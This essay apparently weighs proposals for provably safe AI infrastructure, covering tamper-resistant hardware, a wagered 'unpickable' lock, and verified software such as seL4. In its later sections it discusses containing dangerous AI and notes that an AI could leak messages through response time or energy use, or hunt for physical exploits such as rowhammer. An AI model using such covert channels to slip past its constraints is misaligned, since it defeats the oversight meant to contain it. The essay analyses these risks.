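The first module to reach the highest level was IBM's 4758, which banks used to protect customers' PINs. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, at the University of Cambridge, showed how an insider could extract keys from it in about two days with equipment costing around $1,000. They sent permitted commands to the module's banking software in an order its designers had not considered. The certificate covered only the hardware and the basic software beneath the banking program. Even a perfect proof of tamper detection would not have stopped the attack, because it did not require physical tampering.

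Tamper sensors also cannot detect an attacker who only measures a chip's power consumption or radio emissions, which can reveal its key. The sensors don't help against sabotage at the factory either. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a backdoor in which a rarely used instruction slowly charges a hidden capacitor until it gives the attacker control. They propose to prevent this with provably protected manufacturing and chips designed for easy inspection. This is reasonable, but each such step requires a proof about another machine.

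Sensitive sensors also have a drawback, because a false alarm makes a device lose its keys. If each of a device's six sensors raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, the owner of 1,000 devices loses the keys of about four a week. An attacker can cause such alarms on purpose, and Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the mechanism could be used to disable devices.

Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular device, but she concedes that one must still trust that nobody has altered the hardware. The key shows that the device is the one in which the manufacturer installed it, but not that its transistors match the drawings. Dickson concludes that such proofs will require intensive and continuous physical inspection. With the erasing hardware, one thorough inspection can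 replace many, to the extent that the tamper sensors can be trusted. If inspectors examine a device before it leaves the factory and its key is still there a year later, that is evidence that nobody has opened the device since.

### The lock and the wager

One project Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest is a "provably unpickable mechanical lock". A lock has few parts and no software, so it ought to be among the easiest devices to prove things about.

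In an ordinary door lock, five pairs of small pins stop a cylinder from turning. The right key lifts each pair until the break between its two pins lines up with the cylinder's edge. With ten possible heights for each pair, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible keys. But a lockpicker has to try at most 5 × 10 = 50 positions, because she can feel when each pair is set. The holes for the pins are never perfectly aligned, so when she turns the cylinder slightly, one pair jams before the others. She lifts that pair until it gives way, then moves on to the next. Thieves can be even quicker with a *bump key*, a key filed down at every position, which they tap with a mallet to make the pins jump apart.

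Omohundro wants to separate the part of the lock that senses the key's shape from the part that checks it. The lockpicker could then learn only whether a complete combination opens the lock, and would again have to search 100,000 possibilities. The proof would have to show that no force, movement or sound from the checking part reaches the keyhole. All solid materials bend a little, so two parts in contact always pass on some force. The designer must either show that the mechanism disconnects the parts before it compares anything, or prove that the signal is too weak for the lockpicker's instruments to detect. Either proof must cover every copy within the manufacturing tolerances, and worn locks as well as new ones.

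Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a great proposal and a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach. He predicted that nobody would attempt it, or that it would fail in design, in manufacture or by being pickable, and he offered to bet on this at up to 10 to 1. Ben Goldhaber accepted, with $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has formally verified a design for a mechanical lock, including that nobody can pick it mechanically, and made at least three consistent copies.
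- The proof must cover at least a thousand different keys, and the people who try to pick the lock must get the design in advance.
- If such a lock exists, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick it, for instance in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon, and all have failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- If it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock, or nobody makes a credible attempt, each man gives half his stake to charity.

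Goldhaber at first questioned the need for three copies, since even one verified lock would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock that can be made only once has little practical use, and that somebody might bend a part a few hours into the challenge.

Leaving aside the charity outcome, Goldhaber breaks even at these stakes if his chance of winning is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might still speed up the work. By 21 July 2026, neither man had declared the bet settled.

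If Goldhaber loses at the first deadline because nobody built such a lock, the result will be better evidence about money and interest than about physics. It would still count against the proponents' expectations, because this was meant to be a small first project.

### What counts as picking

Before the two men settled the terms, another commenter suggested that they define "picking". He supposed that it should include using a custom-built device to open the lock without damage, in a way that would surprise a traditional lockpicker, but not using a robot arm to take the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Someone else asked about an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors.

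The adjustable key shows that the proof's usefulness depends on how it defines picking. Suppose the lock has the minimum of 1,000 possible keys, and the adjustable key tries one combination a second. It would open the lock within 17 minutes, even if the sensing and checking parts were perfectly separate. The designer could say that this is trying keys, not picking, and her theorem would be true, but the owner could still be burgled. If she counts it as picking, she has to change the lock. With 100,000 possible keys and a mechanism that allows one attempt a minute, opening the lock this way would take up to 69 days.

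The commenters therefore disagreed about what to do first. One thought an early, loose discussion would at least ensure that both men had the same thing in mind. Another replied that every specification has holes nobody anticipated, so defining picking soundly is a large part of the verification itself. He preferred to let an arbiter judge whether the definition in the eventual proof was adequate. They chose a member of the team that runs LessWrong, who said he did not know much about the field and would probably go by his colleagues' majority vote. So the decision to accept the formal proof would probably rest on a vote among people who had read its definitions. Proofs about software also need people to judge whether their definitions are adequate.

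The bet also relies on testing to decide whether the proof describes the real lock, but a year of failed attempts to open the lock is weak evidence. In 1790 the London locksmith Joseph Bramah's firm put a lock in its shop window and promised 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. No one succeeded until 1851, when the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened it after about 51 hours of work spread over 16 days.

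### The missing examples

A proof that a drone cannot crash, or that a synthesizer cannot make smallpox, would be worth a great deal of money. Dickson argues that several examples would therefore come to mind if such proofs were remotely practical, but that there are none for any engineered system in the world.

Dickson's main comparison is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to verify the landing software. This guaranteed that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but it did not guarantee the landing itself or rule out a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect verification of the software would leave the other 80 per cent.

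He is right that no product comes with an unconditional proof about its physical behaviour. Some proofs about physical behaviour hold under stated assumptions, such as the one about aircraft that follow a collision-avoidance system's advice, but that one was not presented as proof that the system was safe. Verified programs also run inside physical machines. Ammann points to seL4, a small operating system kernel with a complete proof that its code does what its specification says, and to HACMS, a US military research programme that used such methods in vehicles. In one HACMS test, professional hackers who started with control of a camera computer on an unmanned helicopter could not reach the flight controls. That proof protected the helicopter from intruders but not from physical hazards such as bad weather.

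Examples may be missing because such proofs are impossible, or because they have cost more than buyers would pay. The second explanation fits software well. The first proof of seL4 took roughly 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI is quickly reducing the work required, and Dickson himself expects it to help with finding proofs. The past lack of verified software is therefore a poor guide to the next few years.

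Most of the work in proving a lock or a memory chip secure is measuring what the device does and deciding which attacks to include. An AI that finds proofs in seconds would still have to wait for the measurements. AI could help choose and run the experiments, but nobody has yet shown a physical device for which this led to a proof.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project involving Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL that will verify the software that serves language models to many customers at once. A fault in that software could let one customer's queries interfere with another's. ARIA funds Keystone under a 2026 call for security-critical components with machine-checked proofs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects formal verification to secure substantial portions of vulnerable components, but not to eliminate all risks. *The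 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions", and that nobody can yet use such techniques to give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

### How much Ammann claims

Ammann defends a more modest position than the one Dickson attacks. She argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but says it does not guarantee complete safety or a solution to every risk from AI.

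She rejects Dickson's choice between certain proof and mere estimate. A proof can establish a plain fact, such as that two subsystems never run at the same time, or a limit on a probability, such as a chance of at most 1 per cent that a part gets hotter than 15°C. A weaker kind of proof shows that a calculation would approach the right answer if it ran for long enough, but not how far off the answer is when the calculation stops. All of these proofs are relative to a model, and a model, like an enclosure, can be correct without being exact.

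One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers represented with three extra springs. This simplification was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, but Ammann acknowledges that it has no certified error bound. She suggests adding a monitor that compares the real ball's motion with the model's predictions and switches to a backup controller if they disagree.

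Hatfield-Dodds replied that such monitoring is an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He called the approach vaporware and said he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose his bet. Another commenter thought the vaporware label was unfair because the main paper was less than a year old and several projects were under way.

The remark about monitoring is a fair objection to anyone who claims an unconditional guarantee. It doesn't refute Ammann, because her proofs show that a system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether the model is right. How useful this check is depends on whether there is time to react. A robot that misjudges a ball can stop, and a power grid can switch to a cautious mode, but nobody can recall a dangerous strand once a synthesizer has released it, so the synthesizer's proof has to be right from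 the start.

Ammann also limits the approach to fields that scientists understand well and that chaos does not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. One critic asked how she would stop an AI from manipulating the people who read its answers. Her post contains a partial reply. If an AI must prove that its solution is correct and unique, it can only give that solution or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of its own choosing. Another commenter pointed out that the AI could still send a message through its response time or energy use, which are again physical channels that the formal description leaves out.

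For physics, the most important limit is on which opponents a device must withstand. Ammann's proposal is meant for AI systems that are dangerous but "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles in silico", meaning by computation alone. Omohundro wants the most secure infrastructure to withstand any agent that obeys the laws of physics. Ammann's limit is easier to defend, since no engineer can model a principle that nobody knows. But an attacker rarely needs a new principle. Keeping a memory row open too long can flip bits in neighbouring rows, through ordinary physics that the chip's defenders had not taken into account. An AI well within Ammann's limit could search for more effects like this.
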